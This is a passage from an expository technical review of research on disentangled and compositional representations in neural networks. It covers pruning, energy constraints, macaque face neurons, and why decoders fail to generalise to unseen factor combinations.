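Gradient descent can produce better internal structure under other conditions. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of the evolved networks, randomised the other weights and retrained the networks with gradient descent. Some neurons became symmetric, but only with suitable settings. Kumar and colleagues had earlier found that gradient descent got stuck in all three runs on the skull's original wiring.

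Do and colleagues also started from dense networks and pruned them. Whenever two neurons in a layer had nearly the same activity pattern, they removed one at random, trained the remaining network further, and repeated. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric patterns. Other pruning methods did not make the patterns clearer or more symmetric, even when they left the same number of weights. The best depth varied from picture to picture, and shallower and deeper networks did worse.

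Instead of judging by eye, the researchers changed each remaining weight and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. The score is the share of weights for which the model said yes. Three standard pruning methods scored zero on every picture, whereas removing similar neurons always gave a positive score. But the score measures robustness, so weights that do nothing raise it. A score of zero could also mean that the pruned network drew the picture badly before any weight was changed.

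Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. For a network with *L* layers of width *W* that must combine *P* parts, they give an upper bound on the share of good solutions that are compositional:

$$\frac{W!}{(W-P)!\,W^{P(L-1)}}$$

With exactly two layers, this approaches 1 as the width grows, which contradicts their claim that it falls to zero whenever there are at least two layers. They also argue that an upper bound shows there is no other solution for gradient descent to find at the best depth and width, but an upper bound can't show that.

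In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) changed the training objective instead. They trained a small autoencoder to compress the main network's activity patterns and penalised the main network for patterns that the autoencoder could not reconstruct. The autoencoder learned only from the patterns it already reconstructed best. This kept it from adapting to disordered patterns, so the main network had to become more regular. Two of the researchers, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, had also worked on the original hypothesis.

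On the butterfly, successful runs had many more symmetric neurons, but the results varied with the random seed. The networks also drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. One version had many redundant neurons. The penalty encourages regular patterns, but these need not correspond to separate factors.

They also trained small transformers to divide numbers modulo 97. These networks often memorise the training problems long before they can solve new ones, a delay called grokking. The table gives the median number of training steps, over eight runs, to reach 99% accuracy on new problems. The autoencoder compressed the transformer's attention weights, either one connection at a time across many problems or all of a layer's connections for one problem.

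| Autoencoder | One connection, many problems | All connections, one problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98,000 | 98,000 |
| Learns from the best reconstructions | 8,000 | 13,000 |
| Learns from everything | 38,000 | 41,000 |
| Random and fixed | only one run succeeded | 33,000 |

The largest speed-up is about twelvefold, excluding the autoencoder's extra computation. In the last column, even a random autoencoder made learning three times as fast, so part of the benefit may come simply from restricting the activity to a few dimensions. Faster generalisation does not show that the transformer had separated any factors.

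### Evidence from large models

The evidence from large models is mostly behavioural. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not have this problem. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. Kumar and colleagues interpret such failures as signs that a model has separate procedures for the same task.

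However, behaviour is a poor test of the hypothesis, because a fractured network can produce perfect output, as the trained skull network did, and a unified network could still make mistakes for other reasons. A small transformer that other researchers trained on moves in the board game Othello provides more direct evidence. It tracked the board partly through many narrow rules, such as one that applied only when a player had just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 were occupied.

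Sheppard and colleagues describe the evidence on current language models as contradictory. They cite an 18.3% drop in GPT-5's instruction-following when researchers changed a prompt without changing its meaning, but also orderly internal structures for counting, colours and days of the week. The days are a doubtful example of a unified representation, since Llama-3.1-8B seems to use its circle of weekdays as seven separate states. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may form unified representations of topics with plenty of data and fractured representations of other topics.

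If Cammarata's estimate that most neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function is correct, it is evidence against widespread entanglement but not against fracture, because many single-purpose neurons could each handle the same concept in a different context. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025) argues on theoretical grounds that training for predictive accuracy does little to favor representations whose parts can be changed separately. This argument resembles the impossibility theorem for disentanglement, and it better explains why fracture is possible than how often it occurs.

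### Training on many tasks

Structure can also emerge when training does not explicitly target it. W. Jeffrey Johnston and Stefano Fusi (2023) trained networks on many yes-or-no tasks at once, each dividing the space of factors differently. As the number of tasks grew, the factors came to lie along straight directions in the hidden layer. A single task needs only one such direction, but a layer that serves many different tasks needs enough directions to cover all the relevant factors.

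Pantelis Vafidis and colleagues developed a theory for tasks with noisy evidence, in which a network's confidence reveals more than its yes-or-no answer. Suppose a network estimates head angle *a* and hair length *h*, with independent Gaussian errors of spread 1. The first task is to say whether *a* is positive, and the second whether *a* + *h* is positive. The best possible confidence levels are

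$$p_1=\Phi(\hat a),\qquad p_2=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat a+\hat h}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian, and $\hat a$ and $\hat h$ are the estimates. If the network is 84% confident in the first answer and 92% confident in the second, both estimates must be about 1. If each output applies Φ to a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, both estimates are also weighted sums of that layer. Accurate answers to enough different tasks therefore require the factors to be linearly readable.

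This does not make the code axis-aligned, because the output weights can undo any rotation of the hidden layer. The method also relies on supervision, since the experimenter computes the correct answers from the factors. A factor that affects none of the answers may be missing from the code.

Training on more tasks does not help if the tasks have little in common. When Do and colleagues trained one network to draw three different pictures, their pruning method no longer produced clean neurons. They attribute this to the pictures needing different depths.

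Even with a single task, how well a network separates variables depends on which weights can change. *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) compares recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on a task that requires accumulating evidence about hidden variables. Gradient training changed only the input and output connections in one network and all the connections in another. Both networks kept the variables separate after one observation, but by the last observation only the fully trained network still did.

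### Limits on activity

Neurons in the brain cannot fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, proved that these two limits can favour one factor per neuron. In the simplest case, each neuron's activity is a baseline plus a weighted sum of independent factors, all with mean 0, variance $\sigma^2$ and values between $-r$ and $r$. The proof can be put in three steps:

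1. To stay non-negative, neuron *j* with weights $m_{jk}$ needs a baseline of at least $r\sum_k|m_{jk}|$, in case every factor pushes its activity down at once.
2. With the lowest possible baseline, its average squared activity, which represents the energy it uses, is

$$\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]=\sigma^2\sum_k m_{jk}^2+r^2\Big(\sum_k|m_{jk}|\Big)^2$$

3. If the total variance across neurons is fixed, so is the sum of the first terms. The sum of the second terms is smallest when each neuron has at most one non-zero weight.

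For example, a neuron with weights 0.8 and −0.6 has the same variance as one with a single weight of 1. If the factors are uniform between −1 and 1, the mixed neuron needs a baseline of 1.4 instead of 1, and its energy is 2.29 instead of 1.33. The mixed neuron's energy would be lower if the two factors never reached their extremes together.

A second theorem covers networks that receive only a mixture of the factors and must reconstruct it. The published version omitted assumptions that the result needs to be true. The corrected version requires that neural activity be a linear function of the factors, that the total size of the output weights be fixed, and that the factors affect the input in orthogonal directions with equal strength. With equal strengths, a VAE's diagonal posterior cannot determine the axes. The energy limit can, because the factors are bounded and their combinations fill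 a box instead of a round cloud.

In simulations with six factors, linear networks separated the factors only when activity was non-negative and both activity and weights were kept small. Encouraging sparse activity instead did not separate them. The need for all these constraints may help explain why the ReLU networks for the skull were still disordered, since their activity was non-negative but their training had no energy penalty. In deeper networks with nonlinear data, only the later layers separated the factors.

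Whittington and colleagues also tested VAEs on Shapes3D. Forcing the mean codes to be non-negative raised the β-VAE's MIG, and penalising large weights as well generally gave higher scores than any ordinary β-VAE. These models still had a diagonal posterior, so the result shows that the constraints help but not that they would be enough without it.

The energy account addresses entanglement but not duplication. Four copies of a neuron, each with half the activity and half the output weight, use the same energy as the original, so the network could still store one factor in several places.

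The account also makes predictions about the brain. Grid cells fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves, while object-vector cells fire at a particular distance and direction from an object. In simulations where objects changed places between settings, the network developed separate groups of units resembling the two cell types. When the objects always stayed in the same places, the grid patterns shifted towards the objects, much as correlated training factors become entangled in a VAE. This could explain why grid patterns shifted towards rewards in some rodent experiments but not others, although Whittington and colleagues already knew both results when they proposed the explanation.

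### Neurons in the macaque face area

If the brain separates factors, single neurons might match the coordinates of a disentangled model. In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (2021), Higgins, Chang and colleagues compared β-VAEs with earlier recordings from 159 neurons in face area AM of the macaque brain. They trained the models on the same 2,100 face photographs that the monkeys had seen.

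Lasso regression predicted each neuron's firing rate from a model's coordinates. The alignment score is high when a single coordinate accounts for most of each prediction, like DCI completeness with neurons in place of factors. The ceiling for this score came from scoring small subsets of the neurons against the full set. These subsets scored below 1 because several neurons responded similarly. The scores of 51 β-VAEs did not differ reliably from this ceiling.

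Several controls support the match:

- The researchers replaced the recorded responses with linear mixtures of them, and alignment fell sharply. The β-VAEs therefore matched individual neurons much better than other directions in the same space.
- The β-VAEs scored higher than plain autoencoders, ordinary VAEs, PCA, ICA, networks trained to classify faces, and a partly handcrafted face model. They also beat random codes that were equally sparse.
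- Across 400 β-VAEs, alignment had a correlation of 0.96 with UDR, the score that compares training runs without labels.
- The broad pattern held for 62 faces that the models had not seen in training.

The neurons match the coordinates whether or not people can name what the coordinates represent. When 300 people chose labels for the 11 coordinates of one β-VAE, an average of 32% chose the most popular label for a coordinate, compared with about 12% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 11% to 71%, so only some coordinates had a clear meaning.

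A high alignment score means that the part of a neuron's activity the model can predict comes mainly from one coordinate, but that may be only a small part of the neuron's activity. The match also does not show that the brain learns as a β-VAE does, because two systems can arrive at similar codes for different reasons. The energy account predicts neurons tuned to single factors without any VAE objective. *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*, a study of the human face-processing network, describes another route, in which a network trained with labels to recover the shape, texture and lighting of computer-generated faces matched primate face representations better than networks trained to recognise identity. The study also notes that its own disentangled VAE did not seem to capture fine details such as the size and relative position of the eyes, which earlier work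 had found in the primate face areas.

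## Whether disentangled representations help with new tasks

A code can match the true factors, or neurons in a macaque's brain, without being useful for anything else. Bengio and others hoped that disentangled codes would reduce the need for labels, transfer to new settings and work for new combinations of factors. Researchers have since tested each of these separately.

### Predicting factors from few labels

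Locatello and colleagues tested the first hope on the 14,400 VAEs of their benchmark study. For each model, they trained classifiers to predict every factor from the mean code, using 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 labelled pictures, and measured average accuracy on another 10,000. The classifiers were either logistic regressions, which use weighted sums of the coordinates, or gradient-boosted trees, which are collections of small decision trees that split on one coordinate at a time.

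On dSprites and its variants, and to some extent on Shapes3D, models with higher disentanglement scores also gave more accurate classifiers, for every score except Modularity. On other data sets, such as Cars3D, the correlation was weak or absent. Even where it is strong, disentanglement may not be the cause of the higher accuracy. A model that barely records an object's shape will predict shape badly, and it may also get a low MIG, SAP or DCI score, because all three depend on how much information the coordinates contain about the factors. Missing information would then explain both the low accuracy and the low score, regardless of how the remaining information is arranged.

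"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" tests whether disentanglement reduces the number of labels needed for a new task. It divides each model's accuracy with 100 labels by its accuracy with 10,000, so a ratio near 1 means extra labels add little. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. The measure is also flawed, because a poor representation can have a high ratio. For example, a representation that gives 20% accuracy with 100 labels and 22% with 10,000 has a ratio of 0.91, while one that goes from 70% to 95% has a ratio of 0.74. Some AnnealedVAE models had high ratios for this reason.

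The main exception was Shapes3D with gradient-boosted trees, where models with higher DCI and MIG had higher ratios. One would expect trees to benefit because they need many splits to follow a factor spread over several coordinates, whereas logistic regression works equally well on a rotated code. Bertrand, in *Synergies Between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, likewise reports that disentangled codes improve generalisation when the predictor is sparse, meaning it uses only a few coordinates.

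### Picture puzzles

*Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) uses a task modelled on the IQ test known as Raven's matrices. It is harder than naming the factors in a single picture, which a classifier can do well from a code that mixes them. The solver sees a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and six candidates to fill the gap. In each row, between one and three factors stay constant. For example, the objects might all be red in the first row, blue in the second and green in the third, while their sizes vary. The solver has to work out which factors stay constant and choose the candidate that continues the pattern. The researchers made the wrong candidates by changing the right one until it broke the rule.

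"Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?" (van Steenkiste et al., 2019) trained 360 VAEs on single images from Shapes3D and a modified dSprites. It then froze the encoders and trained ten reasoning networks on the codes from each, 3,600 in all. For the first 20,000 training steps, the networks' accuracy correlated strongly with the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores of the codes, somewhat less with DCI disentanglement, and only weakly with MIG and SAP. The FactorVAE score predicted accuracy much better than the VAE's reconstruction error did. By 100,000 steps, the correlation with disentanglement had mostly disappeared, and reconstruction error had become the better predictor.

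So disentangled codes went with faster learning but not with a clearly better final result. The learning was fast only in relative terms, since each step used 32 new puzzles and the period in which disentanglement seemed to help covers up to 640,000 of them. It makes sense that the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores did best, because they test whether a coordinate stays fixed when its factor does, and a solver has to notice this kind of consistency along each row.

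Locatello and colleagues repeated the experiment on Shapes3D with models trained on pairs of pictures. Models with a lower training loss on the pairs led to more accurate puzzle solvers, but again only when few puzzles were available.

Both experiments compare models that differ in more than disentanglement, so the better codes may simply have contained more information about the factors. Reconstruction error does not fully control for this, because the background fills most of a picture and a model can reconstruct nearly every pixel but still lose the shape of a small object. In *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*, Nai, Wen and colleagues conclude from tests on several data sets and training methods that abstract visual reasoning does not require one factor per coordinate. This is compatible with the earlier result, because disentanglement can speed up learning without being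 necessary. Training the same solver on a code and on a rotated copy of it would separate the effect of disentanglement from that of extra information.

### Fairness and unfamiliar pictures

Fairness gives a reason to care about the arrangement of a code even when labels are plentiful. Suppose a company wants to predict a quality *q* and has a code that contains only the mixture $q+0.5s$, where *s* is skin brightness. Both are standard Gaussians, independent of each other. The best prediction of *q* is

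$$0.8\,(q+0.5s)=0.8q+0.4s$$

Changing only a person's skin brightness therefore changes the prediction, although skin brightness is unrelated to *q*. If *q* had its own coordinate, the company could predict from that coordinate alone.

Locatello and colleagues cite work from 2019 in which disentanglement helped isolate an unobserved sensitive variable and so limit its harm to later predictions. They add that the benefit is specific to some notions of disentanglement. A bigger obstacle is that sensitive attributes are often correlated with other factors in real records, and Träuble and colleagues found that VAEs tend to entangle correlated factors. These correlations make the method least dependable in the cases where a company would most need it.

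The evidence on transfer to unfamiliar pictures is discouraging. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023), a dissertation, reports that VAE encoders are usually unreliable on pictures from outside the training distribution. They sometimes got factors wrong even when the values of those factors had appeared in training, seemingly regardless of how disentangled the model was. One VAE that had perfectly separated the factors of its training data always reconstructed objects in new colours using colours from that data.

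### Leaving out combinations

Compositional generalisation requires only that a model handle new combinations of familiar values. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) tested for it by leaving some combinations out of training. A new colour is a different case because it lies outside the training range, so recombining familiar factors could not produce it.

The first results looked good. In *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018), a VAE variant reconstructed thick 7s and narrow 0s after training on handwritten digits without them. *Spatial Broadcast Decoder* (2019) introduced a decoder that copies the code to every pixel and attaches the pixel's position. A VAE with this decoder, trained on pictures with no circles in the middle, still gave circles there nearly the right codes. A VAE with an ordinary decoder learned a highly entangled code.

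Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, point out that the experiment with digits did not compare models with different degrees of disentanglement, so an entangled VAE might have done just as well. It also matters how much is left out of the training data, so they distinguish three kinds of test, shown here with their examples from dSprites.

| Test | What training leaves out | Approximate share of pictures |
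|---|---|---|
| Recombination to element | Small ellipses in the bottom right corner, at one third of the orientations | 1 in 243 |
| Recombination to range | All squares in the right half | 1 in 6 |
| Extrapolation | All shapes in the right half | 1 in 2 |

In the first test, the model has already seen nearly identical pictures, such as the same ellipse at a slightly different angle, so it can succeed by interpolating between them. The second is the real test of composition, because the model has seen squares on the left and hearts and ellipses on the right, and has to combine what it learned from each. The third requires values the model has not seen, so even a fully compositional model might fail.

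The researchers trained a plain VAE, two β-VAEs and three FactorVAEs on dSprites and 3DShapes. All of them passed the first test and failed the other two, regardless of how disentangled they were, but they failed in different ways. When reconstructing a square on the right in dSprites, the entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place. The more disentangled models drew a clean but incorrect shape there, usually the most similar one they had seen in that position.

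They used only three seeds per setting, too few to rule out a small benefit from disentanglement, and reported the most disentangled run. Two further experiments make the result much more convincing. In one, they discarded the encoder and gave a decoder the exact factor values, which are a perfectly disentangled code. The decoder still could not draw the missing combinations in the second test.

In the other experiment, the model had to recombine factors from two pictures by following an instruction, such as to redraw the first with the shape from the second. Training on this task produced fairly disentangled codes, with DCI scores between 0.71 and 0.96. The error, measured as negative log-likelihood, fell from 37 in training to 14 on the held-out cases of the first test. It rose from 50 to 346 on the second test, and from 32 to more than 19,000 on extrapolation.

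### Errors in the encoder

Even if a decoder fails when given perfect codes, the encoder might still work correctly. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Lost in Latent Space* by checking where encoders put the missing combinations. They used the recombination task again and focused on models with disentanglement scores above about 0.95. In such a model, one coordinate tracks shape and another tracks position, so the correct code for a square on the right is known in advance.

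The encoders mapped these squares to the wrong part of the latent space. On dSprites and 3DShapes, the codes for unseen combinations shifted towards those of combinations the model had seen. The shift was smaller on MPI3D, but the codes varied more than they should have. Models made larger errors in shape than in position, size or colour.

The encoder's errors could have come from training alongside a poor decoder. The researchers therefore removed the decoder and trained encoders to output the true factor values directly. These encoders made the same kind of error. In another version, they first trained a whole model on all combinations, froze its decoder, and retrained the encoder with some combinations missing. The decoder could generate every combination, but the encoder still failed. Together with the 2021 result, this means that the encoder and decoder can fail independently.

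The researchers also reproduced the spatial broadcast decoder's earlier success with circles. When they replaced the circles with triangles and squares and kept only the squares out of the middle, the same type of model failed. The original success had depended on a data set with only two factors and a hole that the model could interpolate across.

### Factors that share pixels

All these failures involved shape combined with another factor. Montero and colleagues suspected that the difficulty came from how the factors produce the picture. Floor colour and wall colour affect separate pixels, so a model can learn each one independently. Shape and position together determine the same pixels, so knowing the effect of each factor separately is not enough. For example, a pixel may be white for a square but black for an ellipse at the same position.

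They tested this by leaving combinations of warm floors and cold walls out of the training data in 3DShapes, and combinations of certain object shapes with a salmon background in MPI3D. This time the models put the codes for the missing combinations in the right places and produced correct pictures. The floor and wall colours meet Matthes and colleagues' definition of Type D independence, because no pixel depends on both. On 3DShapes, the successful test also left out a smaller share of the pictures than the failed one, so the type of factor may not explain the whole difference.

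Two more specialised models failed when shape was one of the factors in the missing combination. One was CascadeVAE, which has separate discrete codes that should suit a factor such as shape. The other was a VAE that represents factors as transformations that can be combined. Lukas Schott and colleagues had tested 17 learning methods in 2021, and Montero and colleagues report that these had moderate success on 3DShapes but did much worse on more realistic pictures.

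### A network that knows the coordinates

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, studied a decoder simple enough to show what goes wrong. It receives two coordinates, *x* and *y*, and has to draw a blurred dot, or bump, at that position in a picture of 28 by 28 pixels. The brightness of the pixel in column *i* and row *j* should be

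$$e^{-(i-x)^2/2s^2}\;\cdot\;e^{-(j-y)^2/2s^2}$$

where *s* sets the width of the bump. The first part is a vertical stripe at *x* and the second a horizontal stripe at *y*. Multiplying them leaves only the place where the stripes cross.

The researchers built the code to be perfectly disentangled. In one version, each coordinate is a single number, and in another, each is a separate list of 28 numbers with a small peak at the right position. The training positions formed a square ring with the middle left out, so the training data included every value of *x* and every value of *y* but lacked many combinations of the two.

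The network drew accurate bumps in the ring. For positions in the middle, it usually drew several bumps at once, whichever way the researchers encoded the coordinates. If $D$ is the decoder, its output for an unseen position was roughly

$$D(x,y)\approx D(x,\bar y)+D(\bar x,y)$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are averages of the encoded coordinates over the training set. The network was adding together pictures it had memorised.

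A measure of similarity describes the pattern. Let $\kappa_x$ be 1 if two positions have the same *x* and 0 otherwise, and define $\kappa_y$ in the same way. The network behaved as if the similarity between two positions were

$$\kappa_x+\kappa_y-\kappa_x\kappa_y$$

which is 1 if they share either coordinate. Suppose it has to draw a bump at (14, 14). The training positions (14, 3) and (3, 14) each share one coordinate with the target, so both count as similar, and their bumps appear in the output. The network has kept *x* and *y* apart, but it combines them with "or" when the task needs "and".

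### Where the coordinates mix

To find out where the separation breaks down, Liang and colleagues examined how each layer responds to small changes in *x* and *y*. They scored the layers by

$$1-\frac{|g_{xy}|}{|g_{xx}|+|g_{yy}|}$$

Here $g_{xy}$ is the dot product of the two Jacobian columns, and $g_{xx}$ and $g_{yy}$ are their squared lengths. The score is 1 when the effects of *x* and *y* are orthogonal, and it cannot fall below 0.5. It dropped from layer to layer, as did the accuracy of a linear readout of the coordinates. The task does not require the score to drop, because away from the edges of the picture, moving a correctly drawn bump sideways and moving it upwards have orthogonal effects on the pixels, so a perfect output would score 1.

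They attribute the mixing to the hole in the training data. The decoder has to expand a simple code into 784 pixels, and nothing in training constrains how it does so in the middle, where the distortion was severe. This explanation is less certain than their description of the failure, because fully connected decoders warped the middle in the opposite way and still failed. In another experiment, they trained a network to rotate a picture of the digit 4 but left out angles between 160 and 200 degrees. Its layers stayed smooth, yet for the missing angles it blended the pictures at 160 and 200 degrees. Memorisation can therefore cause the failure without visible warping.

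### Two repairs

The first repair changes the architecture. Every possible value of *x* and of *y* gets its own 28 by 28 grid of numbers, the same shape as the picture, for a total of 56 grids. The network writes each grid as a sum of simple patterns,

$$W=\sum_{n}\lambda_n\,v_n u_n^\top$$

and training adds two penalties. One is the entropy of the squared weights $\lambda_n^2$, scaled to sum to 1, which favours grids made from very few patterns. The other is the variance within each $v_n$ and $u_n$, which discourages the network from memorising individual entries. A pattern that is constant along one direction and peaked along the other is a stripe, and the trained grids did develop stripes.

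With both penalties, the network drew correct bumps at unseen positions, even when the missing region was a corner instead of the middle. Without them, the same architecture had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on unseen ones. The entropy penalty alone helped slightly. The variance penalty alone helped a lot but made the network less accurate on familiar positions, and the combination gave the best results.

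The second repair changes the training data but not the architecture. The researchers added pictures of single stripes, one for each value of *x* and one for each value of *y*, with the other coordinate set to −1 to mark it as absent. A network trained only on stripes produced a cross at unseen positions, although no training image contained two stripes. When the training data also included some ordinary bumps from outside the missing region, the network produced bumps instead of crosses.

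Both repairs make the network draw each factor as a stripe in the picture before combining the two, which makes the combination easy to learn. If each stripe has brightness 1, their sum is 2 where they cross and 1 elsewhere along the stripes, so subtracting 1 and setting negative values to zero leaves only the crossing. This rule is the same at every position, so a network that learns it in the ring can use it in the middle. An abstract code gives the network no stripes to add, and the network can fit the training data by memorising whole bumps.

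However, both repairs rely on knowing in advance how the images are composed. The architecture provides one picture-shaped grid per coordinate value, and its penalties favour stripes, which are the right building blocks for a bump. The added data show each factor in isolation. An equivalent for portraits is hard to imagine, because a photograph cannot show the angle of a head without also showing the head itself. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is a toy and do not claim that either repair will work everywhere.

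### More data instead of more structure

With enough examples, a model may not need a disentangled code to handle new combinations. In a 2020 study cited by Montero and colleagues, Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues examined artificial languages that networks developed to communicate. Both entangled and disentangled languages supported new combinations if the training set was rich enough, although the compositional ones were easier to learn.

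Liang and colleagues measured how many training pictures this alternative requires in their own task. They varied the picture's width *N* and counted the pictures the network needed to place 90% of its outputs correctly. With bumps alone, the number grew roughly as $N^3$, so doubling the width required about eight times as many pictures. With stripes, it grew in proportion to *N*. One data set had 2*N* stripes and about 7*N* bumps, which is about 250 pictures when *N* is 28. The comparison slightly favors the stripes, because the test checks only the position of the brightest pixel, so an output showing a cross can pass.

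Larger image generators may generalise like the networks that memorised bumps. Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli found in 2024 that some diffusion models make new pictures by joining local patches from their training data. Liang and colleagues compare this to their own results, but leave open whether the attention mechanisms in vision transformers and language models favour separate factors strongly enough to avoid it. Success on an unusual prompt would not settle the question, because the training set may contain something very close to it. An experimenter can remove every square on the right from dSprites, but it is much harder to be sure that a combination is missing from billions of internet pictures.
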